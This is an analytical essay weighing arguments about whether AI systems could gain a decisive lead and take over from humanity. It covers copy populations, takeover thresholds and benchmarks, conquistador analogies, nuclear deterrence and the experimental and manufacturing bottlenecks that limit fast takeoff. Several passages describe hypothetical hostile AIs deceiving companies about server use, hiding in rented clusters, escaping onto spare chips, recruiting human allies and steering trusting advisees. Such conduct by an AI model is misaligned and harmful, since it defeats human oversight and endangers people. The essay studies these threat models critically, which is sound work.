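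Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, compares minds by how good they are at getting what they want. He argues that if AIs are better at this than people and want different things, they will reshape the world to suit themselves, which follows almost by definition. But getting what you want depends on resources as well as intelligence, so the argument still has to show that AIs would have enough of both to outdo people.

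Pimpale doubts that the technology used to defeat humanity would come as a complete surprise. An early superintelligence would probably develop technologies that people already anticipate before unknown ones, and an attacker with rivals close behind would have good reason to use the first one that worked. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, defenders can already identify most of the likely dangers.

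### A population of copies

Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superpowers at all. Suppose an AI can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the developer could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training compute / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year).

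He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations and running it takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and research how to run more copies on each chip.

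Both inputs come from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, assuming the system arrives around 2036. Karnofsky notes that a later arrival would make the population larger, because the system would need more training. An earlier arrival would make it smaller, and Clark and Christiano now think AI could take over AI research well before 2036.

Karnofsky's training figure needs the larger correction. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28 operations to train, a hundredth of his figure. His estimate of the computing power needed to run the AI still looks reasonable. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second needs about 10^14 operations a second. Cotra's central estimate was ten times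 higher.

Karnofsky's formula spreads the training compute over a year, but the developer still owns the chips when training ends. If training took about four months, the same chips can run roughly three times as many copies at once as the formula implies.

| Assumptions | Copies for one year on the training compute | Copies at once on the training chips |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's: 10^30 to train, 10^14 a second to run | 300 million | 1 billion |
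| 10^28 to train, 10^14 a second to run | 3 million | 10 million |
| 10^28 to train, 10^15 a second to run | 300,000 | 1 million |
| 10^28 to train, 10^11 a second to run | 3 billion | 10 billion |

With the updated inputs, copies of the first human-level system would not come close to outnumbering people, so the argument depends on growth. The last row shows what happens if software becomes a thousand times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of a gain of about that size within a year of full automation. Developers would use some of that gain to build smarter systems rather than run more copies, so the actual population would be smaller than the row shows but more capable.

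A thousand times as many copies would also advance research only about 63 times as fast, using the discount that Davidson and Houlden apply for duplicated work. The discount should be smaller for tasks that divide neatly, such as searching millions of programs for security holes. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), who works at RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a laboratory announced that it had the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Even the least favourable row of the table reaches that number. Mitre expects such a workforce to upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, which would be serious but well short of defeating humanity.

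An obvious objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people can switch the servers off. He expects hostile AIs to look for a headquarters where they can safely run servers and build equipment. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or deceive a company into thinking that its servers are doing ordinary work. Either could happen, but the hidden population of AIs would be much smaller than the official one. A rented cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, could run at most 100,000 copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs. The AIs would need to stay hidden long enough to grow in number, or keep most of their copies working inside companies that still trusted them.

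Using very few AIs does not by itself protect humanity. If the world has plenty of chips and people allow human-level AI on only a few of them, a single escaped system could copy itself onto the rest and meet little competition. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares this situation to dry tinder everywhere waiting for a spark.

His argument also assumes that AI systems everywhere coordinate against people. He grants that competing AIs would maintain a balance of power if they didn't, and says the total strength of the AIs on one side and the humans on the other is what matters. His conclusion depends heavily on this premise. If one company's systems make up a fifth of all AI copies and the others stay loyal to their owners, the attackers face four loyal copies for every one of their own, not counting the humans. If every company's systems join in, the defenders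 lose their best tools when they need them. The loyalty of the other AIs could matter more than a tenfold change in the size of the population.

### Too late for institutions to act

Greenblatt proposed a threshold for takeover-capable AI that depends only on whether institutions could still stop the AI within a few months, regardless of how it would win. Delaying a takeover counts as preventing it. A hostile copy running secretly inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could still defeat it by making the company improve its security. An AI does qualify if a small group of people could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention, so the threshold covers human coups as well as takeovers by the AI itself.

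The threshold depends on how quickly people respond, so the same system could be takeover-capable in a country where regulators learn about new models from press releases but harmless in one where inspectors work inside the laboratories. Once a system crosses the threshold, a public warning loses most of its value. Outsiders needed about 16 weeks to learn that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 might have crossed an early warning threshold. If the response to a hostile system were delayed by a similar amount, most of the few months would pass before anyone began to act.

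Military institutions are slower still. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that even modest modifications to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A takeoff lasting months would be over long before such a programme produced anything.

Governments can move faster by skipping their own procedures, but only if they believe that the danger is near. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive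 measures, which would have meant bypassing the usual process. A disagreement over the definition could therefore delay an urgent government response by weeks.

### How many hours long is a takeover?

A threshold would be more useful if evaluators could test for it. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups concerned about extinction from AI, run a website called TakeOverBench that tracks progress towards four takeover scenarios. It uses benchmarks for nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, hacking and long-term planning. Originally, an AI scored 100% for planning if it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

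One of the project's contributors conceded that the eight-hour mark was somewhat arbitrary. A commenter objected that METR's working lower bound was 40 hours, then called that figure an initial guess at a level that should trigger a warning. The commenter reasoned that people can't start a viable company with a plan that takes a week to carry out. An AI would need large advantages of other kinds to do something equivalent while evading detection. The website raised its mark to 40 hours in January 2026.

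Models have since gone far past this mark on software tasks that are easy to check, by Redwood Research's estimate, and they have not taken over. Nobody is trying to make the AI fail at those tasks, so they differ from stealing a company's servers while its security staff hunt for the intruder, even if both would take a person the same number of hours.

A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to plans with many steps. An AI that succeeds at each task half the time will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts. Its chances are much better if it can notice its failures and try again without being noticed, so whether people detect the first failure matters as much as the length of the task. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are, and that researchers often haven't run the relevant benchmarks on the newest models.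 Task length is useful for tracking a trend, but nobody has a good reason to set a red line at any particular number of hours.

### Conquest with a modest edge

Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* offers three cases against the rule of thumb that one party can conquer everyone else only if it starts with, or later gains, more power than all of them combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Two years later Cortés had conquered the empire. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he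 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo accepts that European weapons and ships helped, but doesn't think they explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country far better, would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He suspects that the invaders also needed their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés. The invaders knew when they could break their word, and the locals often misjudged them.

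By analogy, an AI might only have to be somewhat better than its opponents at strategy, propaganda and running military software, without any new physical technology. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. He also notes that the conquistadors succeeded even though they fought one another throughout. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him that was twice the size of his own. Rivalry among AIs therefore might not save their victims.

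The usual objection is that disease and local allies account for much of the conquest. When Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Smallpox had swept through the region the year before. The Incas were in a civil war and a devastating plague when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo replies that smallpox came to Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and then fought his way out of the city. It also struck Cortés's allies, and an enormous army still defended the capital. He thinks disease mattered mainly because it spread chaos that the invaders could exploit, and it played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading more history has not changed his overall opinion.

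The reply about Afonso is weaker than it looks, because he captured ports but did not bring down the empires behind them. Cortés and Pizarro did bring down empires, but during epidemics. None of the three cases shows a tiny force with a modest edge conquering a large society that was healthy and at peace. A world undergoing a rapid takeoff might also be in turmoil, with mass unemployment or a war over AI, but that is a further assumption.

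The objection about allies is weaker, because winning allies was how the conquistadors fought. An AI could look for allies among people who want money or power, and among other AI systems. But although the Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled over them, they had no wish to live in an empty country. Pizarro's conquest also took about 40 years to complete, and in one rebellion the Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The cases therefore make it more believable that an AI with a modest advantage could gain power over people, but they are much weaker evidence that it could kill everyone, because it would eventually have to do without human allies.

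### Could a lead cancel nuclear deterrence?

Several countries can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing a war, which neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could do. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explain that a richer and more advanced rival can't impose its will on a country with a *second-strike capability* on the matters that country cares about most. Such a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea, yet their power to coerce either country is quite limited.

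An attacker can try to defeat a second strike by destroying all the victim's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cutting the communications through which leaders order a launch, or shooting down whatever the victim launches. AI could help with each of these by sifting satellite images for mobile launchers, searching noisy data for faint traces of submarines, finding flaws in military networks, and distinguishing warheads from decoys.

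Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a lead in AI would be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation by a country with time to react. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can hang nets over roads, build decoys and drive their launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. British submarines carry sealed letters that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. A missile defence that could stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's, might cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

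The attacker also has to succeed everywhere on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal. Suppose it has to destroy 300 separate targets. Even if each attack independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5%. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9% raises the overall chance to about 74%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize that would make such a gamble worthwhile:

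*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the first strike succeeds completely, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. If *I* is small, a strike with a 5% chance of success requires a prize worth 19 times the damage, and one with a 74% chance requires a prize worth about a third of it. The paper contrasts this with a race to build AGI, where it makes the disputed assumption that the winner dominates so completely that nobody can strike back.

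Some strategists would settle for less than complete success. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academics who study deterrence reply that no sane leader would accept either loss. Better AI can't resolve this disagreement, because it is political.

Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. On this view, the obstacles to a first strike are financial, and AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader can afford to intercept the few missiles that survive its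 first strike.

But the example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall brings the interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes the two sides even. Even a tenfold fall would be hard. In Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, research, development and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from parts and factory work. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too, since much of their price covers engineering and testing, but even a modest shortfall from the forecast would undermine the example.

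Speed could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states will be vulnerable for a time. Rivals would see a missile shield being built, but they might not notice that AI had suddenly made an opponent much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Even in a fast takeoff, a government would have to trust the system. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, let alone launch hundreds of warheads on that basis.

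AI can also help people hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making deception easier and so keeping deterrence intact. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same phrase for a possible superweapon that would hide an attacker's intentions. Both uses make sense, because a state may need to hide its missiles from an attacker, and an attacker may need to hide its preparations.

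Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, such as crippling their infrastructure with cyberweapons, but their nuclear deterrent would remain intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome the deterrent as well. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They use the comparison to illustrate an overwhelming advantage, whereas Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to illustrate a modest one.

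Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they expect threatened states to resort to sabotage, and they hope this prospect will discourage anyone from trying for a strategic monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states might even risk nuclear war to stop a rival, especially if its AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons quickly, instead of relying entirely on being first.

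### An attacker without a country

Nearly all of this analysis is about states that control their AI.

| Analysis | Who would hold the advantage | An AI acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | a state using AI | no |
| Pimpale, on deterrence | a state using AI | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | mainly a state using AI | yes, as a separate threat |
| Mitre | states in most of the five problems, individuals in one | yes, in one of the five |
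| Frelinger and Mueller | a state using AI | no |

Only one of Mitre's five problems, "artificial entities", concerns an AI that escapes human control and resists being turned off, and Mitre doesn't estimate how capable such an AI would have to be. Of the other four, three concern rival states (a sudden "wonder weapon", a broad shift in military power and the instability of a race) and one concerns amateurs who get help with dangerous weapons.

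Deterrence works on an attacker that can be located and has something to lose. A hostile AI running in American data centres has no cities of its own, and the United States could hardly punish it by firing missiles at data centres in Virginia. The AI might also disguise its actions as those of another government, so that the victims threatened the wrong party. In the formula for a first strike, *D* would be whatever damage the AI itself cared about. *D* is very large for an AI that depends on human power stations and chip factories, because a nuclear war would destroy much of what keeps it running. It could be small for a self-sufficient AI with equipment in many places, so nuclear weapons restrain an AI mainly for as long as it needs the things they would destroy.

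An AI acting alone might never have to locate a submarine. If it worked through people who trusted it, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of advisers who end up in charge, those people would still control the weapons but would follow its advice. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power might bypass nuclear weapons, but he thinks states with secure arsenals would still be hard to coerce. Their record of resisting sanctions and cyberattacks supports him, but in all those cases the governments knew who their opponent was.

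Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work when others know about them from those that work only in secret. A government can reveal a powerful weapon and get its way by threatening to use it. A secret drone force built by an AI company is useful only while the state doesn't know about it, so the company can benefit only by using it, which is likely to hurt more people. A hostile AI would mostly be in the company's position, at least at first, because people could still switch it off if they found out too early. It would therefore have little reason to give a warning.

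North Korea has a thousandth of its opponents' economic strength, but it survives because attacking it would do them too much harm. This is reassuring about conflicts between states, but less so about AI. Karnofsky expects that an AI headquarters could become safe in the same way, by acquiring enough destructive power and human allies that governments hesitated to attack it. The AI would then have time to grow. It would need a far smaller capability gap to reach that position than to defeat humanity outright, and governments might not agree that it was an enemy until it was already safe from attack.

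## Can intelligence make up for slow experiments and missing factories?

Intelligence can make up for some slow experiments and missing factories, but probably not within days. Power over the physical world takes tests, materials and production, and an AI can't get these just by thinking. This is the strongest objection to a sudden decisive lead, because it would hold even for an AI far better than every human scientist.

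### Thinking 100 times as fast

Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new weapon, five of them spent thinking and five running experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in 18 days, but the experiments would still take five years. The whole project would take 5.05 years, which is just under twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would only make it exactly twice as fast.

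In general, if experiments take up a share *e* of the original time and thinking becomes *s* times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*).

| Experiments' share of the original time | Speed-up with thinking 100 times as fast | Speed-up if experiments also take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 18 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 53 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 92 times |

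In the last column, the AI also saves nine-tenths of the experimental time, for example by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations. This saving matters far more than how fast the AI thinks. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much experimental work a more intelligent AI can avoid, which varies widely between fields. A shortage of chips can also slow experiments in AI research, but those experiments run at the speed of computers.

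### Research, weapons and persuasion

Scenarios of a quick takeover usually depend on the AI speeding up science, building new weapons and winning people over, each of which is harder than it sounds.

Science has far more researchers and money than it had 70 years ago, but the pace of progress has not obviously increased. In many fields, the main limit seems to be the data that instruments can collect. Scientists often make the same breakthrough independently at around the same time, which suggests that breakthroughs happen once their prerequisites are in place and that one more genius would not have made them much sooner. But problems get harder as a field advances, so progress might have slowed a lot without the extra researchers.

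New weapons need precision manufacturing, special materials, repeated testing and skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Yudkowsky's best-known scenario skips nearly all of this. In it, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Nobody has built such a factory, and it is hard to see how an AI could know, without years of laboratory research, that its design would work.

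The F-35 and the carrier are imperfect comparisons, because they are huge machines built by large organisations that were learning as they went. Engineers who already know how to build something are much faster than engineers building it for the first time, and a good enough designer might need far fewer prototypes. An AI could also choose among many possible technologies, and it needs only one in which intelligence can replace most of the testing.

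The remaining obstacle is persuading large numbers of people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan got people to obey them through their personal presence and victories, which an AI communicating by text or video would struggle to match. It could use a human front man, but would then depend on him. It could pay people, but governments can freeze its accounts. General intelligence doesn't automatically bring social skill either, since many intelligent people never become good at managing others.

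This last obstacle looks like the weakest. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and talk with many people, so they get plenty of practice. More importantly, most takeover plans don't require a mass following. An AI doesn't need loyalty from a contractor who thinks the job is ordinary, and people who held power unofficially have often governed through a few officials.

### Plans that have to work the first time

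An AI that fails in public may not get a second attempt, so it would have reason to work out its whole plan in advance. But some steps can't be worked out in advance, however much computing power it has.

Physicists know the equation that governs how atoms bond, but solving it exactly, even for small systems, can take more bits of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so they use approximations. The simplest common one treats the electrons as if they were spread evenly, and it gets basic electronic properties of ordinary crystals badly wrong. More computing power doesn't fix this, because the error is in the approximation. The only way to find out whether an approximation is good enough for a new material is to make the material and measure it.

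In other cases the necessary information is missing. Nobody can reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their conversations. However closely an AI studies a video of a falling apple, the video doesn't show that masses attract each other, because the apple's pull on the Earth is far too small for the camera to detect.

If a plan contains steps like these, the AI has to experiment. Experiments take time, can fail, and produce orders, deliveries and accidents that people could notice. This is a strong argument against takeover scenarios that depend on an untested invention and leave no room for error. It is weaker against scenarios with a patient AI, because only the final attack has to work the first time. The AI could test the components separately, in ordinary laboratories and under innocent pretexts.

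Approximations can also be surprisingly good. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that researchers have used to predict more than 200 million protein structures. Finding these by experiment might have taken millions of years of researchers' time. AlphaFold could learn from structures that people had measured over several decades, so it didn't need to solve the equations for every electron. An AI designing a machine unlike anything in nature would have much less data to learn from. It would also have to predict how the machine behaves, which is harder than predicting the shape of a protein.

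### Capability and power

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have clouded the discussion, and that it is clearer to separate *capability* from *power* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is what a system can do given the means, and power is how much it can actually change in the world.

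*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare two views of how people could lose control of AI. On the superintelligence view, more capable models inevitably become more powerful, so the task is to keep control of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think the step from capability to power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation, and they want safety work to concentrate on that step. In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor adds that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through the choices of people and institutions.

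The distinction between capability and power is sound, and takeover arguments often don't explain how an AI would turn one into the other. But people may well choose to give AI power. A company whose AI can spend money, change code and run machinery without waiting for approval will often beat a competitor that insists on human sign-off. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will remove many of the obstacles that slow the spread of AI. An AI can also gain some kinds of power without anyone's permission, for example by breaking into a network.

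Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns a similar distinction into a formula. Luuk, who works in drug research at Pfizer, writes a system's impact as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*,

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers the harm that someone with enough authority can do without understanding much.

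The same expression can be written as *C* × (1 + *K* + *IK*). Without control there is no impact, and doubling control doubles the impact. Raising intelligence from nothing to the maximum increases the impact by at most half. These results follow from the form of the equation, which Luuk describes as an accounting device rather than a measured law, so they aren't evidence that control matters more than intelligence. The equation also describes a single moment, whereas the fear is that an intelligent system will use its intelligence to get more knowledge and control.

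### A simulated search for discoveries

Luuk simulates the growth of knowledge. In the simulation, an agent looks for discoveries that increase its capabilities. It faces 100 real hypotheses, some of which would help it if confirmed, and a number of duds that never help. The agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others, just as nobody could build a transistor without knowing about semiconductors. To motivate this, Luuk points out that Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements of the next 2,000 years.

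At each step, the agent picks one hypothesis and tests it. If the hypothesis helps, the agent adds it to its knowledge, and if not, it has wasted the test. Intelligence affects only the choice. A "regular" agent picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time and picks at random otherwise, while a "superintelligent" one picks the best 90% of the time. A test takes the same time for both. If *r* is the share of available hypotheses that would help, the superintelligent agent's advantage is

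(0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*).

The advantage is only 1.7 when half of the hypotheses would help, because random picks often succeed, and about 6 when one in 20 would help. It cannot exceed 9, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. In the simulation, the pool changes as the agents work through it, so the measured advantages differ somewhat from those the formula gives.

Luuk ran six scenarios that differ in how much the agent knows at the start, how many duds there are for each real hypothesis (the *noise ratio*), how long a test takes, and whether there are *chokepoints*. Chokepoints are ten hypotheses that many others depend on and that the agent can test only after a long wait for authorisation. The times below are averages over 100 runs, and one unit is the time a digital test takes.

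| Scenario | Known at the start | Noise ratio | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | none | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 to 1 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 10% | 9 to 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with chokepoints | 10% | 9 to 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 10% | 9 to 1 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
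| Physical with chokepoints | 10% | 9 to 1 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The top two rows lead to what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. In the easiest scenario, most of the knowledge already exists and there are no duds, so the regular agent also finds the remaining discoveries quickly, and the superintelligent agent's advantage is only a factor of 1.8. Adding duds raises the advantage to 7.5 because the regular agent now wastes most of its tests. The superintelligent agent takes about as long as before, 13 steps instead of 12.

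Intelligence therefore gives a large advantage only on problems where ordinary researchers waste most of their effort. In the physical sciences, these problems usually require slow tests, which even a researcher who always chose the best experiment couldn't skip. Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through new physical technology has to explain how the AI could finish those tests in time. Luuk accepts that purely digital work, such as searching for flaws in software, is an exception, because an AI can gain a large advantage there in a short time.

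### How much the simulation settles

The dilemma is a useful correction to arguments that treat a large advantage and a rapid takeoff as the same thing. It doesn't show that a takeoff would be slow, because the most important numbers are assumptions.

The ceiling of nine comes from assuming that the regular agent picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time. Luuk also tried a regular agent that picks it only 0.9% of the time, and the superintelligent agent then finished the physical scenario 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured which of these regular agents is more like a human scientist.

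The time per test is an even bigger assumption. A physical test takes 100 units, so the superintelligent agent's 979 units amount to only about ten tests, compared with 88 for the regular agent. The implications for people depend entirely on how long a test takes.

| Length of one physical test | Superintelligent agent | Regular agent |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 10 days | 3 months |
| A month | 10 months | 7 years |
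| A year | 10 years | 88 years |

If each test takes a day, the simulation describes a fast takeoff through physical science, but if each takes a year, people would have a decade to respond. The number of tests is also specific to the invented problem, and the real one might need three or 3,000.

Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest commitment, and argues that an AI would have to use some of its tests to validate any better method of testing. That is true, but the AI would only have to validate the method once, and every later test would benefit. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

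The simulation also allows only one answer per test. Luuk thinks more informative experiments would make little difference, because a perfect agent already wastes almost no tests. But even the perfect agent has to confirm each useful hypothesis separately, whereas a single prototype can confirm several at once. Since only tests take time in the simulation, the AI gets no benefit from thinking faster, but real projects stop for months while people analyse results, write proposals and wait for meetings.

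The results for chokepoints are more encouraging, with some reservations. Luuk finds that chokepoints slow the superintelligent agent most in relative terms, because it wastes so little time without them. In the digital scenario they make it almost five times slower, compared with 1.6 times for the regular agent. But they delay the regular agent by more steps, 56 rather than 41, and the superintelligent agent still finishes nearly three times sooner. For defenders, the 41 extra steps matter more than the ratio, because they give defenders more time to notice and respond.

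No agent in the simulation can forge an authorisation or trick someone into giving one. Luuk argues that a well-designed system requires several people to approve through separate channels, so fooling one of them isn't enough. But Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting control is futile and the only option left is alignment, which means making the AI's goals safe.

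When the problem is easy, the dilemma is also less comforting than it sounds. If an AI is only a dozen quick steps from a catastrophic capability, it doesn't help much that people could have reached it in 22 steps.

### Where experiments hold progress back

Mathematics shows how fast AI can make progress when it needs no experiments. Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have produced original proofs on long-standing open problems. A mathematician's work is almost all thinking, and a computer can check a proof, so *e* in the formula for the speed-up is close to zero.

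But a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone uses it to build something, and that requires experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, because they first needed an accelerator powerful enough to produce it. Better theorists could not have shortened that wait by much. In drug development, Luuk notes, making a candidate molecule takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. An attacker could skip the trials that protect patients, but would still need to know whether its weapon worked.

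Laboratory biology lies somewhere between these extremes. AlphaFold made many experiments unnecessary at one stage of the work, but the next stage still requires growing cells, which takes as long as before. Forethought therefore expects the most acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much less in high-energy physics and drug development.

Even in slow fields, an AI could learn much more from each experiment. Forethought imagines it spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also study old data that people never had time to examine, and run many experiments in parallel. Parallel work has limits, because some experiments depend on the results of others, and some take a long time, such as testing how a material holds up after a year of wear.

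The AI might not need to discover anything. If existing knowledge is enough for a catastrophe, as in Luuk's two easier scenarios, the AI only has to find and combine the results of past experiments. Luuk replies that control then becomes the bottleneck, since the AI still has to obtain the materials or the authority to act. Luuk is right, and this is a good reason to guard existing weapons and infrastructure.

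An AI could get much of what it lacks by hiring or deceiving people. Contract laboratories run experiments for clients they have never met, and manufacturers build parts from drawings without knowing what the finished product will do. An AI with money could rent a large share of the world's equipment this way. This helps less with speed than with access, because the AI would still have to work at the suppliers' pace. Each order would also give someone another chance to ask questions.

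### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought estimates how much all this would speed up technology overall. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI researchers that developers could run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI increases about 2.5-fold and the efficiency with which AI uses it increases about tenfold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to this faster rate.

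Because research has diminishing returns, effort has to grow faster than output. Forethought calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of that decade, nearly doubling every year. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. This would be enough for more than 300 years of progress if progress depended only on thinking.

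Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. To allow for experiments and equipment, it rounds the required increase in effort up to 1,000 times and then multiplies that by ten. The conservative scenario still exceeds this larger requirement a thousandfold.

The factor of ten is the weak point because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always compensate for slow experiments. In the formula for the speed-up, no amount of thinking can compensate for the experiments that remain. Making a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so the experiments an AI can't avoid or shorten must take up no more than a tenth of the original time. Forethought may be right that this is achievable on average, but the size of the AI workforce doesn't show that it is.

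Forethought also points out that overall progress is an average, so medicine and particle physics could stall while other fields advance quickly. In a conflict, the average matters less than the technologies that would decide the outcome. Humanity would have more time than the average implies if all the decisive weapons needed slow experiments, but less if even one of them needed hardly any.

Even a century of progress in a decade would not immediately give an AI a decisive lead. At that rate, it would need three years to build Kokotajlo's 30-year lead, even if it kept every discovery to itself and human technology stood still. The lead would be smaller if people could use equally good AI.

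### Robots that build robots

New designs still need factories. At present, the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow, because a company can buy more machines but can't manufacture people to run them. If robots could do the work, they could build more robots and factories, and industry would grow by reproducing itself. Forethought calls this an *industrial explosion*.

Binder estimates how fast automated industry could grow, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, adds the robots and chips this requires, and then looks for the mix of industries that can copy itself fastest. If a set of machines can make an equal set in a year while replacing its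 own worn-out parts, output doubles every year.

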